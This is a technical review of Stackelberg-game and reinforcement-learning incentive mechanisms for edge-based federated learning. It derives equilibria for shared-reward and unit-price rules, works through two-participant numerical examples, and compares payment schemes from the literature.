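# Stackelberg games and deep reinforcement learning for pricing and contribution in edge-based federated learning

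## Edge-based federated learning, payment for participation and leader-follower games

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that never leaves the devices holding it. Each device trains its own copy of the model and sends the updated copy to a central server, which merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. Edge-based federated learning applies it at the edge of a network, on phones, sensors and small local computers close to where the data is produced.

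Those machines often belong to people or firms that gain little from the finished model, and training uses up their energy and time. The server can pay them to take part. Researchers often model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the server commits to a payment first and the device owners then choose how much to contribute. If the server has information on everyone's costs, it can calculate the best payment. Otherwise, some researchers use deep reinforcement learning (DRL) agents, programs that search for a good payment or contribution by trial and error.

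### One round of training

In *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (2019), Lim, Luong and colleagues describe a network of three layers: end devices such as phones, edge nodes near them, and a cloud server. Designs differ in which layer trains the model. McMahan and colleagues used phones, while *A Learning-based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses edge computers, each training on data gathered from nearby connected devices. The roles are the same in both designs. The server (also called the aggregator, parameter server, model owner or task publisher) announces the task and any payment, and combines the results. A participant (also called a client, worker or edge node) is a device or edge computer that trains the shared model on its own data.

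Training proceeds in rounds. In the procedure of McMahan and colleagues, the server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each participant then runs gradient descent on its own data: it computes how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error, nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over one or more passes through the data. It returns the new weights, and the data stay where they are. The server averages what comes back, counting each participant in proportion to its data:

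w = (x₁/X)·w₁ + (x₂/X)·w₂ + … + (x_N/X)·w_N

Here wₙ is the model that participant n returns, xₙ is the number of examples it trained on, and X is the total. Three participants with 100, 300 and 600 examples would get weights of 10%, 30% and 60%. Participants receive the new average at the start of the next round.

Weighting by size treats every example equally, because the model's average error over all the data equals the size-weighted average of its errors on each participant's share. Averaging the weights of neural networks need not produce a good model in general. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. Averaging them produced a bad model when they started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, the average had a much lower error on the full training set than either model alone. Federated learning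 meets this second condition because every round starts from a shared model.

The weighting also makes the amount of data a natural, though imperfect, measure of what a participant supplies. McMahan and colleagues stress that one person's phone does not hold a representative sample of everyone's data, so a thousand examples from one phone may improve the model more than a thousand from another. Zhan and colleagues leave this difference out of their game by assuming that all data have the same quality and come from the same distribution.

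### What participation costs, and the case for payment

A participant spends energy on computing and on sending. *Pinching Antennas-Assisted Low-Latency Federated Learning Over Multi-User Wireless Networks* (2026) uses a common formula for the energy of one round:

E = ξ·C·x·f² + P·t

The first term is the computing energy, which is the product of the number of examples x, the processor cycles C that each example takes, the square of the processor's clock speed f, and a hardware constant ξ. The second term is the upload energy, which is transmission power P times transmission time t. Computing energy doubles if the number of examples doubles, and it quadruples if the clock speed doubles, although the computation then takes half as long.

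Game models usually simplify these costs further. Zhan and colleagues make both the computing cost and the communication cost proportional to the amount of data. This is reasonable for computing at a fixed speed but harder to defend for communication, since a participant uploads the same number of weights whether it trained on ten examples or ten thousand.

The f² term in the formula is also unreliable. It comes from a rule of thumb that a processor's power rises with the cube of its speed, which assumes that voltage rises in proportion to speed. *A Methodology to Assess Power Modeling in Energy-Aware Federated Learning* (2026) tested the rule on two Android phones, a Google Pixel 8 Pro and a Samsung A16. The cubic rule, using a single constant averaged over a phone's lowest and highest speeds, differed from the measured power by up to 959%. A formula that used the actual voltage stayed within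 10%. A server could therefore solve its pricing problem correctly and still set the wrong payment because its cost estimates were wrong.

*Moss* (2025), which proposes a way to federate devices that run different models, reports the energy used by whole training runs on a Huawei phone whose full battery holds 66.6 kilojoules. Its own method used 7.2 kilojoules on average, about a tenth of the battery. The older method that used the most energy needed 79.6 kilojoules, more than a full charge. These totals are partly extrapolated from measurements of five rounds, scaled up to the number of rounds each method needed.

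Whether computing or sending uses more resources depends on the setting. McMahan and colleagues considered computation "essentially free" compared with communication for many models, with uploads limited to about a megabyte per second, but they were mainly concerned with the number of rounds, not battery use. *Energy-Efficient Federated Learning with Relay-Assisted Aggregation in IIoT Networks* (2025) simulated a small factory with clear radio links and updates of only 10 kilobits, and found that communication took 5% to 10% of each sensor's energy. The paper expects sending to use at least as much energy as computing when updates are in the megabits.

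The argument for payment starts from what Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, call the participation dilemma. Each participant bears the expense of computing and sending updates, along with some remaining privacy risk, while the benefits are late, uncertain and shared by everyone who receives the model. A hospital with good records might reasonably decline to help improve a model for others with poor ones. Some participants will try to get the model without contributing anything.

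McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part only when charged, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Participation then takes very little from the owner, so the argument for payment is weaker. Payment matters more when the participant is a business running its own edge computers, or when the server needs fresh data at a time that does not suit the owner.

### Utility, best response and Nash equilibrium

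In game theory, each player tries to maximise a quantity called its utility. A participant's utility is usually the payment it receives minus the cost of contributing, and the server's is the value of the better model minus what it pays out. Each participant chooses its contribution, x, which is most often an amount of data but sometimes computing power or a probability of taking part.

A best response is the choice that maximises a player's utility given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best response at once, so that no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In symbols, for every participant n and every alternative contribution xₙ,

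uₙ(xₙ*, x₋ₙ*) ≥ uₙ(xₙ, x₋ₙ*)

where the stars mark the equilibrium choices and x₋ₙ stands for the contributions of everyone except n. An equilibrium is stable in this sense only. It need not be good for the players, and a group that changed its choices together might do better.

Other participants' choices matter to a participant when they affect its payment. Under a shared-reward rule, the server splits a fixed total, τ, in proportion to contributions, so when one participant contributes more data, the others' shares shrink. Under a unit-price rule, the server pays a stated price for each unit contributed, and in the simplest case a participant can ignore what the others do.

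### Stackelberg games

The leader-follower game comes from the study of markets with few sellers. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg set it out in 1934 in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, published in English in 2011 as *Market Structure and Equilibrium*. In his model, one firm fixes its output first and the other observes it before choosing its own, whereas in Augustin Cournot's older model the two firms choose at the same time. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, writes on the publisher's page for the book that the model anticipated the much later idea of subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan must be the best one from every point in the game onwards.

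Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, states that the leader's commitment must be irreversible and that the follower must see it before moving. He uses a small game to show why this matters. Each cell lists the leader's utility first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

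If both move at once, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does (1 against 0, or 3 against 2). The follower can see that, so it plays Left. Both get 1, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

If the leader now commits first, we can solve the game by backward induction, which Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define as finding the best choice at the last move and then working back towards the first. If the leader commits to Up, the follower's best response is Left and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower's best response is Right and the leader gets 2. So the leader commits to Down and gets 2, and the follower gets 1.

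The leader gains by committing to Down, which would be a mistake in the simultaneous game. Announcing Down without committing to it would not help, because the leader could always gain one more unit by switching to Up. The follower would expect the switch and play Left.

Federated learning fits the same pattern, with the server as leader and the participants as followers. Backward induction first finds how much the participants would choose to contribute for each payment the server might announce. If participants affect one another, this means finding a Nash equilibrium among them. The server then picks the payment that leaves it best off given those responses, and the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Here too, the leader must be committed to its promise, because the server would save money by not paying once it has the updates, and participants who foresaw this would not train. The model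 assumes that a contract, a reputation or something else makes the promise binding.

### Hidden costs and hidden actions

The server can work out every response in advance only if it knows each participant's utility, including its costs. This is called complete information. Under incomplete information, players do not know one another's costs, resources or preferences. According to the online economics library Econlib, John Nash had concentrated on games in which each player knew the others' preferences, and John Harsanyi asked what would change if they did not. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967) lets each player be one of several "types". A type describes what the player wants and how likely it thinks each type is among the others. For example, a server might not know whether a particular phone has low or high running costs, but believe that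 seven in ten phones have low costs, and choose the payment that does best on average.

A participant's hidden costs, unlike its hidden actions, exist before the server announces any payment. They depend on facts such as the price of its electricity or the age of its processor. The server can try to learn these costs by offering several contracts, each specifying a contribution and its payment, so that participants with different costs choose different contracts.

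A hidden action is something the participant does afterwards. The standard example is insurance, where people with full cover may become more careless, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016). Economists call this problem moral hazard. In federated learning, a participant paid for training on a thousand examples might use a hundred. Knowing the participant's electricity bill would not help the server here. The server has to tie the payment to something it can check, perhaps the update's effect on the model's accuracy, but Zhan and colleagues argue that this effect is hard to predict or assign. Much work on federated learning assumes that participants train honestly on real data, which Lim and colleagues concede "may not always be realistic".

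Participants may also not know how much the others contribute. Under a shared reward, each participant needs to know the others' total contribution to calculate its own best response. In Zhan and colleagues' view, participants will keep their contribution decisions private and so will have no formula for their best choice.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience instead of using the formula. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went, and the state then changes. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy.

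In Zhan and colleagues' formulation of the server's problem, the state is a record of recent payments and the contributions that followed them, and the action is the next payment. A natural reward is the server's utility for the round. The agent does not need a participant's cost as an input, because the record already reflects the effects of that cost. It does need many rounds to learn, which is expensive if each is a real training round with real payments. Learning is also harder when the participants are learning too, because their responses keep changing.

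Many such agents have two networks. The actor is the policy and chooses actions, while the critic estimates how much reward to expect from a given state. Zhan and colleagues use an actor-critic method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO makes actions more likely if they earn more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely otherwise. However, its training objective does not increase further once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction, say 20%, from its old value in one update. In the paper's tests on seven simulated robot tasks, the method averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

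### Kinds of evidence

Research on these pricing games draws on several kinds of evidence. Mathematical analysis can establish what rational players would do if their utilities had the assumed form, but not whether real device owners have such utilities. Simulations with programs as players let researchers check whether learning agents reach the calculated equilibrium or earn more than agents using a rival method, but only under costs the researchers chose. Learning theory identifies conditions that guarantee a learning procedure ends up at or near a Stackelberg equilibrium, and its theorems are useful to the extent that those conditions hold in practice. Measurements on phones and edge computers replace assumed energy use and running times with real ones, but they don't show how much money an owner would want in return. Finding out whether payment changes who takes part, and how much they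 contribute, requires deployments with owners who are free to refuse.

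## Mathematical analysis of a shared reward when costs are known

If the server knows everyone's costs, it can solve the shared-reward game exactly by backward induction. Yang, Xue and colleagues derived this solution in *Crowdsourcing to Smartphones* in 2012, four years before federated learning was introduced, for a scheme that paid phone owners to collect sensor readings. Zhan and colleagues derived the same formula in nearly the same steps in their 2020 paper on edge-based federated learning.

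### The game

Each participant n chooses a contribution xₙ, which is zero or more units of data. If τ is the total payment, X the total contribution and cₙ the participant's cost per unit, its utility (payment minus cost) is

uₙ = τ·xₙ/X − cₙ·xₙ

The server's utility is

u(τ) = λ·g(X) − τ

where g(X) is the accuracy of a model trained on X units of data and λ converts accuracy into value. The function g is concave, meaning that each extra unit of data improves the model by less than the one before.

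In the phone-sensing game, owners choose how long to leave their sensors running, but their utility has exactly this form. The server's utility is different. Yang and colleagues value the contributions at λ·log(1 + Σ log(1 + xₙ)), so an hour from a new phone is worth more than another hour from a phone that has already supplied several. Zhan and colleagues count only the total contribution, which makes the server's problem easier to solve but gives the server no reason to prefer data from many sources.

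*A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Cao, Gao and Huang, 2025) applies the game to organisations that buy their training data from workers, so cₙ is mainly the price an organisation pays for a unit of data.

Economists call this kind of game a Tullock contest. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) defines it with the same utility function, but with the prize set to 1. Its example is Bitcoin mining, in which a miner's expected reward is proportional to its share of the computing power. Theorems about these contests also apply to federated learning with a shared reward.

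### The best response

Suppose the other participants contribute S units between them. Participant n then receives τ·xₙ/(xₙ + S), and its utility changes with its own contribution at the rate

duₙ/dxₙ = τ·S/(xₙ + S)² − cₙ

The first term is what a little more data would earn, and the second is what it would cost. The earnings shrink as xₙ grows, so utility has a single peak, at the point where the two terms are equal:

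xₙ = √(τ·S/cₙ) − S

If this is zero or negative, which happens when cₙ·S is at least τ, the best response is to contribute nothing.

As the others' total contribution grows, a participant's best response first rises and then falls. With a payment of 4.5 and a unit cost of 1.5, it contributes most (0.75 units) when the others also supply 0.75 in total, and it drops out once they supply 3. If the others supply nothing, it has no best response, because any positive contribution earns the whole payment and a smaller one always costs less.

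### The equilibrium contributions

In a Nash equilibrium, every active participant (one that contributes something) is at its peak. For each of them,

τ·(X − xₙ)/X² = cₙ

Let M be the number of active participants and C the sum of their unit costs. Adding up the M equations turns the left side into τ·(M − 1)/X, because the xₙ add up to X. This gives the total contribution:

X = (M − 1)·τ/C

Putting the total back into each participant's equation gives its own contribution:

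xₙ = X·(1 − (M − 1)·cₙ/C)

These formulas are easier to read in terms of the average payment per unit, p = τ/X, which equals C/(M − 1). Competition for the fixed total payment τ determines p; the server does not announce it. Participant n's share of the data, and so of the payment, is 1 − cₙ/p. Its utility is τ times the square of that share.

### Who takes part

A participant contributes only if its unit cost is below p. But p itself depends on who takes part, so Yang and colleagues find the active group step by step:

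1. Sort the participants by unit cost and start with the two cheapest.
2. Calculate p for the group so far. If the next cheapest participant's cost is below p, add it to the group.
3. Repeat until a participant fails the test. That participant and all the more expensive ones contribute nothing.

With costs of 1.5, 4, 5 and 6, for example, the two cheapest participants give p = 5.5, so the participant with a cost of 5 joins. That lowers p to 5.25, and the participant with a cost of 6 stays out. In the simulations of Yang and colleagues, the calculation took less than half a millisecond for 1,000 users.

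The payment τ appears nowhere in this test. Doubling it doubles every active participant's contribution and brings in nobody new.

The test can also exclude most participants when their costs differ. If 1,000 participants have costs evenly spaced from 1 to 10, only the 16 with the lowest costs contribute, because competition among them pushes p down to about 1.14. If all participants have the same cost, all of them take part. Yang and colleagues saw the same tendency in simulations with 1,000 users, where fewer took part as the range of costs widened. This could be a serious drawback in federated learning, where one device's data may not resemble another's and the server may want data from a wide range of owners.

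### Why there is only one equilibrium

If the participants could settle on several different equilibria, the server could not predict their response and so could not choose its payment. Yang and colleagues prove in four steps that the equilibrium is unique.

1. At least two participants contribute. If nobody did, any one of them could supply a little and collect the whole payment. If only one did, it could halve its contribution and still collect the whole payment.
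2. Once we know which participants are active, the formulas above fix all their contributions.
3. If a participant is active, so is everyone whose cost is the same or lower. A participant that contributes nothing would gain p − cₙ per unit from starting to contribute. Since p is above the cost of every active participant, this gain is positive for anyone at least as cheap as one of them.
4. The active group therefore consists of the k cheapest participants for some k, and only one k works. If the group were smaller than the one the test selects, the next participant would gain by joining. If it were larger, the formula would give its most expensive member a contribution of zero or less.

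Zhan and colleagues argue that an equilibrium exists by using a general theorem that requires continuous utilities. Utilities here are discontinuous where everybody contributes zero, because if one participant then contributes even the smallest amount, their payment jumps to τ. The conclusion is still right, because the method of Yang and colleagues constructs the equilibrium directly, without the theorem.

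### The server's best payment

The server then chooses τ to maximize its utility. The total contribution is τ/p, and p does not depend on τ, so this utility is λ·g(τ/p) − τ. If g is strictly concave and flattens out enough, exactly one τ maximizes the utility. That τ and the participants' responses to it form the unique Stackelberg equilibrium.

A common choice is g(X) = α·ln(1 + βX), where α and β are constants. Cao and colleagues derive the best payment for this case:

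τ* = λα − C/(β·(M − 1))

With λα = 10 and β = 1, the server's value is 10·ln(1 + X) and the formula becomes

τ* = 10 − C/(M − 1)

The last term is p, so the server pays less in total when participants have higher costs. Higher costs make each unit of data more expensive, and the server responds by buying less. If p is 10 or more, the server does best to pay nothing, and the procedure of Cao and colleagues ends the game at that point.

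### An example with two participants

Zhan and colleagues use two participants with unit costs of 1.5 and 4 as their main test case. Here C is 5.5 and M is 2, so p = 5.5 and the best payment is 10 − 5.5 = 4.5. The total contribution is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82 units. The participant with the lower cost supplies 73% of it (0.60 units) and the other supplies 27% (0.22 units).

The server values the data at 10·ln(1.82), or 5.98, so its utility after paying the reward is 1.48. The participant with the lower unit cost receives 3.27 and the other receives 1.23. Each incurs a total cost of 0.89, because with two participants xₙ·cₙ equals τ·c₁·c₂/(c₁ + c₂)² for both. Their utilities are therefore 2.38 and 0.33.

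The settings in Zhan and colleagues' paper appear to contain a mistake. They list both λ = 10 and g(X) = 10·ln(1 + X), which together would make the server's value 100·ln(1 + X) and its best payment 94.5. But they report a payment of 4.5, which fits only a total value of 10·ln(1 + X).

### How much value the shared reward loses

The payment only transfers money from the server to the participants, so the total surplus (the sum of everyone's utilities) is the value of the data minus the cost of supplying it. At the equilibrium, this surplus is about 4.19.

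The functions already given are enough to compare the equilibrium with the best attainable outcome, which neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues do. In the best outcome, the cheaper participant supplies all the data, since every unit from the other costs 2.5 more. It supplies data until one more unit is worth only what it costs, which happens when 10/(1 + X) = 1.5, or X = 5.67.

| | Equilibrium | Highest total surplus |
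|---|---|---|
| Cheaper participant supplies | 0.60 | 5.67 |
| Costlier participant supplies | 0.22 | 0 |
| Value of the data | 5.98 | 18.97 |
| Cost of supplying it | 1.79 | 8.50 |
| Total surplus | 4.19 | 10.47 |

The equilibrium thus achieves 40% of the possible surplus. It loses 6.28, of which 5.72 comes from buying far too little data and 0.56 from buying some of the data from the participant with higher costs.

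At the equilibrium, the lower-cost participant receives 5.5 per unit and spends only 1.5, but it gains nothing by supplying more. The total payment is fixed, so extra data lowers the payment per unit on everything it already supplies, which would not happen under a unit-price rule. Its extra revenue comes only from the other participant's share and is exactly 1.5 per extra unit, which equals its cost. The server must raise τ by 5.5 to get one more unit, so it stops buying when a unit is worth 5.5 to it, although the lower-cost participant could produce one for 1.5.

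A larger payment could recover part of the lost surplus. Total surplus under this rule peaks at about 7.41, when τ is 19.7, but the server would then lose 4.48, so it would not choose this payment. Even this peak is below 10.47, because the higher-cost participant would still supply 27% of the data.

Competition between similar participants removes most of the loss. With two participants who both have a cost of 1.5, the server pays 7 and the total surplus is 8.54. With ten such participants, p falls to 1.67, the server pays 8.33, and the surplus reaches 10.42, which is almost the maximum. The large loss in the example therefore comes from having only two participants with very different costs, and we should not expect it every time a server uses a shared reward.

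### Whether participants would reach the equilibrium

The uniqueness proof identifies the one equilibrium where the participants could settle, but doesn't show that they would reach it. Participants who knew all the costs could calculate it. Otherwise they might adjust step by step, responding to each other's last choices.

In the example, alternating best responses approach the equilibrium quickly. Suppose the payment is 4.5 and the higher-cost participant starts at 0.10. The lower-cost participant's best response is 0.45, and the other then moves to 0.26. The next three responses are 0.62, 0.21 and 0.59, which are already close to the equilibrium values of 0.60 for the lower-cost participant and 0.22 for the other.

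Players who take turns giving their best response may not converge when their costs are further apart. Ghosh and Goldberg show that two such players can cycle forever if one's cost is at least 6.25 times the other's. The low-cost player contributes so much that the other drops out. The low-cost player then cuts its contribution to a small amount, and the other returns. In their simulations, players with a smaller cost ratio always converged, and the ratio in the example above is only 2.67.

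The cycles depend on players jumping straight to their best response. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2024) proves that players who move gradually towards their best response always converge to the equilibrium, however different their costs are. The paper concludes that the equilibrium reliably predicts behaviour in these contests. For federated learning, this holds only if participants can observe the others' total contribution.

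### What the formulas assume

**Linear costs.** The formulas require every unit of data to cost a participant the same amount. *Incentive Mechanisms for Crowdsensing* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2015), the journal version of the phone-sensing paper, warns that the results "do not straightforwardly extend to the nonlinear cost functions". Elkind and colleagues note that there is still exactly one equilibrium if costs are convex, meaning that an extra unit never costs less than the one before. Costs could easily be convex. A device that has to finish by a deadline must run its processor faster to handle more data, and by the common energy formula its energy use then grows with the cube of the amount of data. The equilibrium would still be unique, but the server would have to find it numerically.

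Fixed costs, such as the cost of uploading the model, cause a bigger problem. Cao and colleagues include a fixed cost, but it disappears when they differentiate the utility. Under their rule, participants leave the game only if their calculated contribution is not positive, so a participant could stay and still lose money. In the two-participant example, suppose that the payment is 4.5 and taking part costs each participant a further 0.4. The participant with higher costs would earn less than 0.4 from the contest, so it would leave. The other would then cut its contribution to almost nothing, which would make it worthwhile for the first to return, so no pair of contributions is stable.

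The rule pays the same for every unit of contribution, which makes sense only if all units are equally useful. This assumption is easy to relax when the server knows the quality of each participant's data. *CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025) multiplies each contribution by two scores before dividing the payment. One score measures how closely the participant's data match the overall distribution, and the other measures how reliably the participant warns the server of a corrupted model.

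Mathematically, a quality score only changes a participant's cost per useful unit of data. If the costlier participant's data count double, that cost falls from 4 to 2. The same formulas apply, with X now meaning the total number of useful units, and the server's best payment rises from 4.5 to 6.5. The difficulty is measuring quality when the server cannot see the data.

The server has to know the value function g before it can choose a payment. Zhan and colleagues measured accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and fitted the curve 0.04308·ln(1 + 138300·x), where x is the number of images. At 60,000 images the curve gives 98%, in line with their measurements. But it gives 51% for a model trained on a single image, when guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. It also passes 100% at about 87,000 images. The measurements support diminishing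 returns, but the curve is not reliable outside the range they cover. For a new task, the server would have to estimate g before it had trained the model.

The server also needs to know how many participants are active and the sum of their costs. The 2015 paper by Yang and colleagues assumes that the server knows which unit costs occur and how common each one is, and suggests that it could learn this from past data. A new service would have no such data.

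Zhan and colleagues assume a fixed set of participants. In a large group, one departure changes little. But in the two-participant example, if the participant with the higher cost left after the server had promised 4.5, the other could collect the whole reward while contributing almost no data.

A participant cannot train on more data than it has. Zhan and colleagues include this limit in the best response, but their equilibrium formula applies only when no participant reaches it. Suppose the cheaper participant in the example has only 0.3 units of data. A server that knows every cost exactly but overlooks this limit will still pay 4.5. The costlier participant then raises its contribution to 0.28, but the total falls from 0.82 to 0.58, and the server's utility falls from 1.48 to 0.08. The server would do better to pay 2.27, about half as much, which is just enough for the cheaper participant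 to use all its data. Its utility would then be 1.18.

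## Mathematical analysis of other payment rules and of games with three or more levels

Under a shared reward, a participant that supplies more data lowers the payment per unit for everyone, including itself. A unit-price rule removes this effect and gives a very different result in the two-participant example. Researchers have also changed what the server pays for, let the participants set the prices, and added levels to the game, such as a company that sells energy to the participants.

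### A unit price in the two-participant example

If the server pays a price p for each unit of data, participant n's utility is

uₙ = (p − cₙ)·xₙ

A participant contributes nothing if the price is below its unit cost and all its data if the price is above it. If the two are equal, its utility is zero however much it supplies.

In the example, the unit costs are 1.5 and 4, and the server values X units of data at 10·ln(1 + X). When costs are known and no data limit binds, the server does best by offering 1.5 per unit and buying about 5.67 units, all from the cheaper participant. This maximizes total surplus, and the server keeps all of it, about 10.47, compared with 1.48 under the shared reward.

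The server has to state a quantity as well as a price, because at exactly 1.5 per unit the cheaper participant has no reason to supply 5.67 units rather than none. If the server offered 1.51 per unit for up to 5.67 units, the participant would gain 0.06. Without the upper limit, the participant would sell everything it had, and if it had 100 units, the server would owe 151 for data worth 46. At 1.4 per unit the server would get no data, whereas a shared reward of any size attracts at least two contributors.

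A data limit makes the unit price less profitable for the server. If the cheaper participant has only 0.3 units of data, the server does best to offer both participants 4 per unit, buy 1.5 units in total and keep 3.16. That is still more than the 1.18 it could get from a shared reward in the same situation.

The server also cannot take the whole surplus if each extra unit costs more than the last. If the two participants' total costs for x units are 0.75x² and 2x², their marginal costs at one unit are 1.5 and 4. Each now has a single best response to any price, and both take part. The server offers 1.85 per unit and buys 1.70 units, fewer than the 2.57 that would maximise total surplus, because a higher price would apply to every unit it buys. Total surplus is still 92% of the maximum, and the participants receive about a fifth of it.

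### Paying for speed and local effort

A server may need faster participants more than it needs more data, because in a synchronous round it cannot average the updates until the slowest participant has finished. In *Motivating Workers in Federated Learning*, Sarikaya and Ercetin (2019) therefore model a server that pays for processor speed. They cite experiments on Amazon's cloud computers in which some workers were five times slower than usual.

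In their model, xₙ is the speed that participant n chooses, pₙ is the price the server offers it per unit of speed, and kₙ is the number of processor cycles its task takes. The time it needs is random, with an average of kₙ/xₙ. Its utility is

uₙ = pₙ·xₙ − κ·kₙ·xₙ²

where κ is a hardware constant. The best response is xₙ = pₙ/(2κkₙ), unless that exceeds the processor's maximum speed. At this response the payment is exactly twice the energy cost, so half of it is profit.

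The server minimises V·E[T] plus its total payments, where E[T] is the expected time until the last participant finishes and V is the value of saving a unit of time. It also has a budget, B. If time is valuable enough, it spends the whole budget, and if all K participants are identical, it offers each of them

p = √(2Bκk/K)

Putting this price into the best response shows how the length of a round depends on the number of participants:

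E[T] = k·√(2κkK/B)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

With four participants instead of one, a round takes about 4.2 times as long on average. Each participant receives a quarter of the budget, which halves its speed, and the slowest of the four takes about 2.1 times the average time. But data from more participants can reduce the number of rounds. In Sarikaya and Ercetin's simulations with handwritten digits, total training time first fell and then rose as participants joined. The best number of participants was higher when the budget was larger or the target error was lower.

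There is no simple formula for the prices when participants differ, but a case with two participants shows the pattern. Suppose one needs twice as many processor cycles as the other and the server spends its whole budget. Solving the conditions numerically gives the participant that needs more cycles 72% of the money. It runs its processor 14% faster than the other but still takes about 1.8 times as long on average. A shared reward instead gives most of the money to the participant with the lowest costs.

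In *Federated Learning for Edge Networks* (Khan, Pandey and colleagues, 2019), a base station acts as the server and pays devices for the amount of local training they do. It announces a reward rate, for instance in dollars per iteration, and each device chooses how many iterations to run before it uploads its model and how fast to run its processor. More local training uses more of the device's energy but reduces the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. The base station's utility depends on that number of rounds, while a device's depends on the reward rate and the accuracy of its local solution.

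The devices and the base station reach an equilibrium through repeated adjustment. The devices report their best responses to the current rate, and the base station evaluates them and announces a new rate, until the model is accurate enough. In a simulation with five devices, higher rates led to more local iterations. A device with a slow connection also trained more between uploads, because each upload took longer. Khan and colleagues state that the devices' equilibrium is unique, but they do not give the utility formulas, so readers cannot check the claim.

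A participant can also sell some of its privacy. In *FEDBUD* (2026), edge nodes choose a batch size (the number of examples used in each training step) and a privacy budget for every round. A larger privacy budget allows an update to reveal more about the node's data. Each node has one limit on the sum of its squared batch sizes over all rounds and another on the sum of its squared privacy budgets, so using more in one round leaves less for the others.

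### Participants who set the price

Those who train the model can move first instead of the server. *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) compares Stackelberg models from ten settings, and the trainers lead in only two of them. In one, edge computer operators set prices, and a cloud coordinator decides how much sensor data to send to each. An operator eventually stops benefiting from raising its price because the coordinator sends it less data.

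The other is the model of Feng, Niyato and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Service Pricing and Cooperative Relay Communication for Federated Learning*. Each device announces a price pₙ for a unit of its data, and the model owner decides how much to buy. The owner values xₙ units from device n at aₙ − bₙ·exp(−hₙxₙ), where aₙ, bₙ and hₙ are constants, and adds up these values over all devices. Its best response is to buy

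xₙ = (1/hₙ)·ln(hₙbₙ/pₙ)

from each device whose price is below hₙbₙ. A device's profit is its revenue minus the cost of computing and sending, plus or minus any fees for relaying.

Relaying makes the devices' decisions affect one another. A device can send its update through a neighbour, which charges a fee and averages the update with its own, but the update must arrive before the neighbour finishes training. In a simulation with nine devices, one slow device charged the lowest price and so sold the most data. It took so long to train that two of its neighbours had time to send their updates through it.

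Feng and colleagues write that accuracy depends on the total amount of data, but their formula gives each device's data a separate value. The owner's demand for one device's data therefore does not depend on the other devices' prices, and every device is a monopolist. If we ignore relaying and any price ceiling, the first device in their simulation would charge about 55 for a unit that costs it 0.0043 to process. At that price, the owner would buy enough to obtain 63% of the value the device's data could provide.

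If data from different devices were interchangeable, sellers would have to compete. In the two-participant example, the lower-cost participant would charge 3.87, just below the other's cost of 4, and sell 1.58 units. The table compares the three arrangements with the original linear costs and no data limits.

| | Shared reward | Server sets unit price | Participants set unit prices |
|---|---|---|---|
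| Units of data bought | 0.82 | 5.67 | 1.58 |
| Server's utility | 1.48 | 10.47 | 3.36 |
| Cheaper participant's utility | 2.38 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Costlier participant's utility | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Total surplus | 4.19 | 10.47 | 7.11 |

The server and the lower-cost participant each do best when they set the price themselves. The higher-cost participant earns something only under the shared reward. *A Multi-stage Incentive Mechanism Model for Federated Learning* argues on ethical grounds for letting data owners lead, because schemes led by the model owner typically minimise what data owners receive. The unit price of 1.5 is an extreme case of this, although it also produces the most surplus to divide.

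### Personal prices for taking part

In *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2023), the server pays participants according to how often they take part. Participant n chooses its probability xₙ of joining each round. The server offers it a personal price pₙ and pays it pₙ·xₙ.

If some participants join less often than others, their data would normally have too little influence. The server corrects this by dividing each update by the participant's probability of joining. An update from someone who joins one round in four counts four times as much, so their data have the right weight on average. However, rare and heavily weighted updates make training less steady. Luo and colleagues prove that the model's expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

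constant + Σ dₙ·(1 − xₙ)/xₙ

Here dₙ is larger for participants with more data or larger gradients and shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The proof requires the error to be a strongly convex function of the model's weights, which rules out most neural networks.

The server chooses prices to minimise this bound within a budget B. Participant n's utility is

uₙ = pₙ·xₙ − cₙ·xₙ² + vₙ·(reduction in the model's error)

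The last term is what the participant gains from having a better model for its own use. Using the bound in place of the actual error, the best response satisfies

2cₙxₙ = pₙ + vₙdₙ/xₙ²

so the participant joins more often until the extra cost equals the extra payment plus its own benefit. At the server's optimum, every participant whose probability is below its maximum satisfies

4cₙxₙ³/dₙ + vₙ = L

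where L is the same for all of them. It is the extra budget the server would need to lower the bound by one unit, at the current rate.

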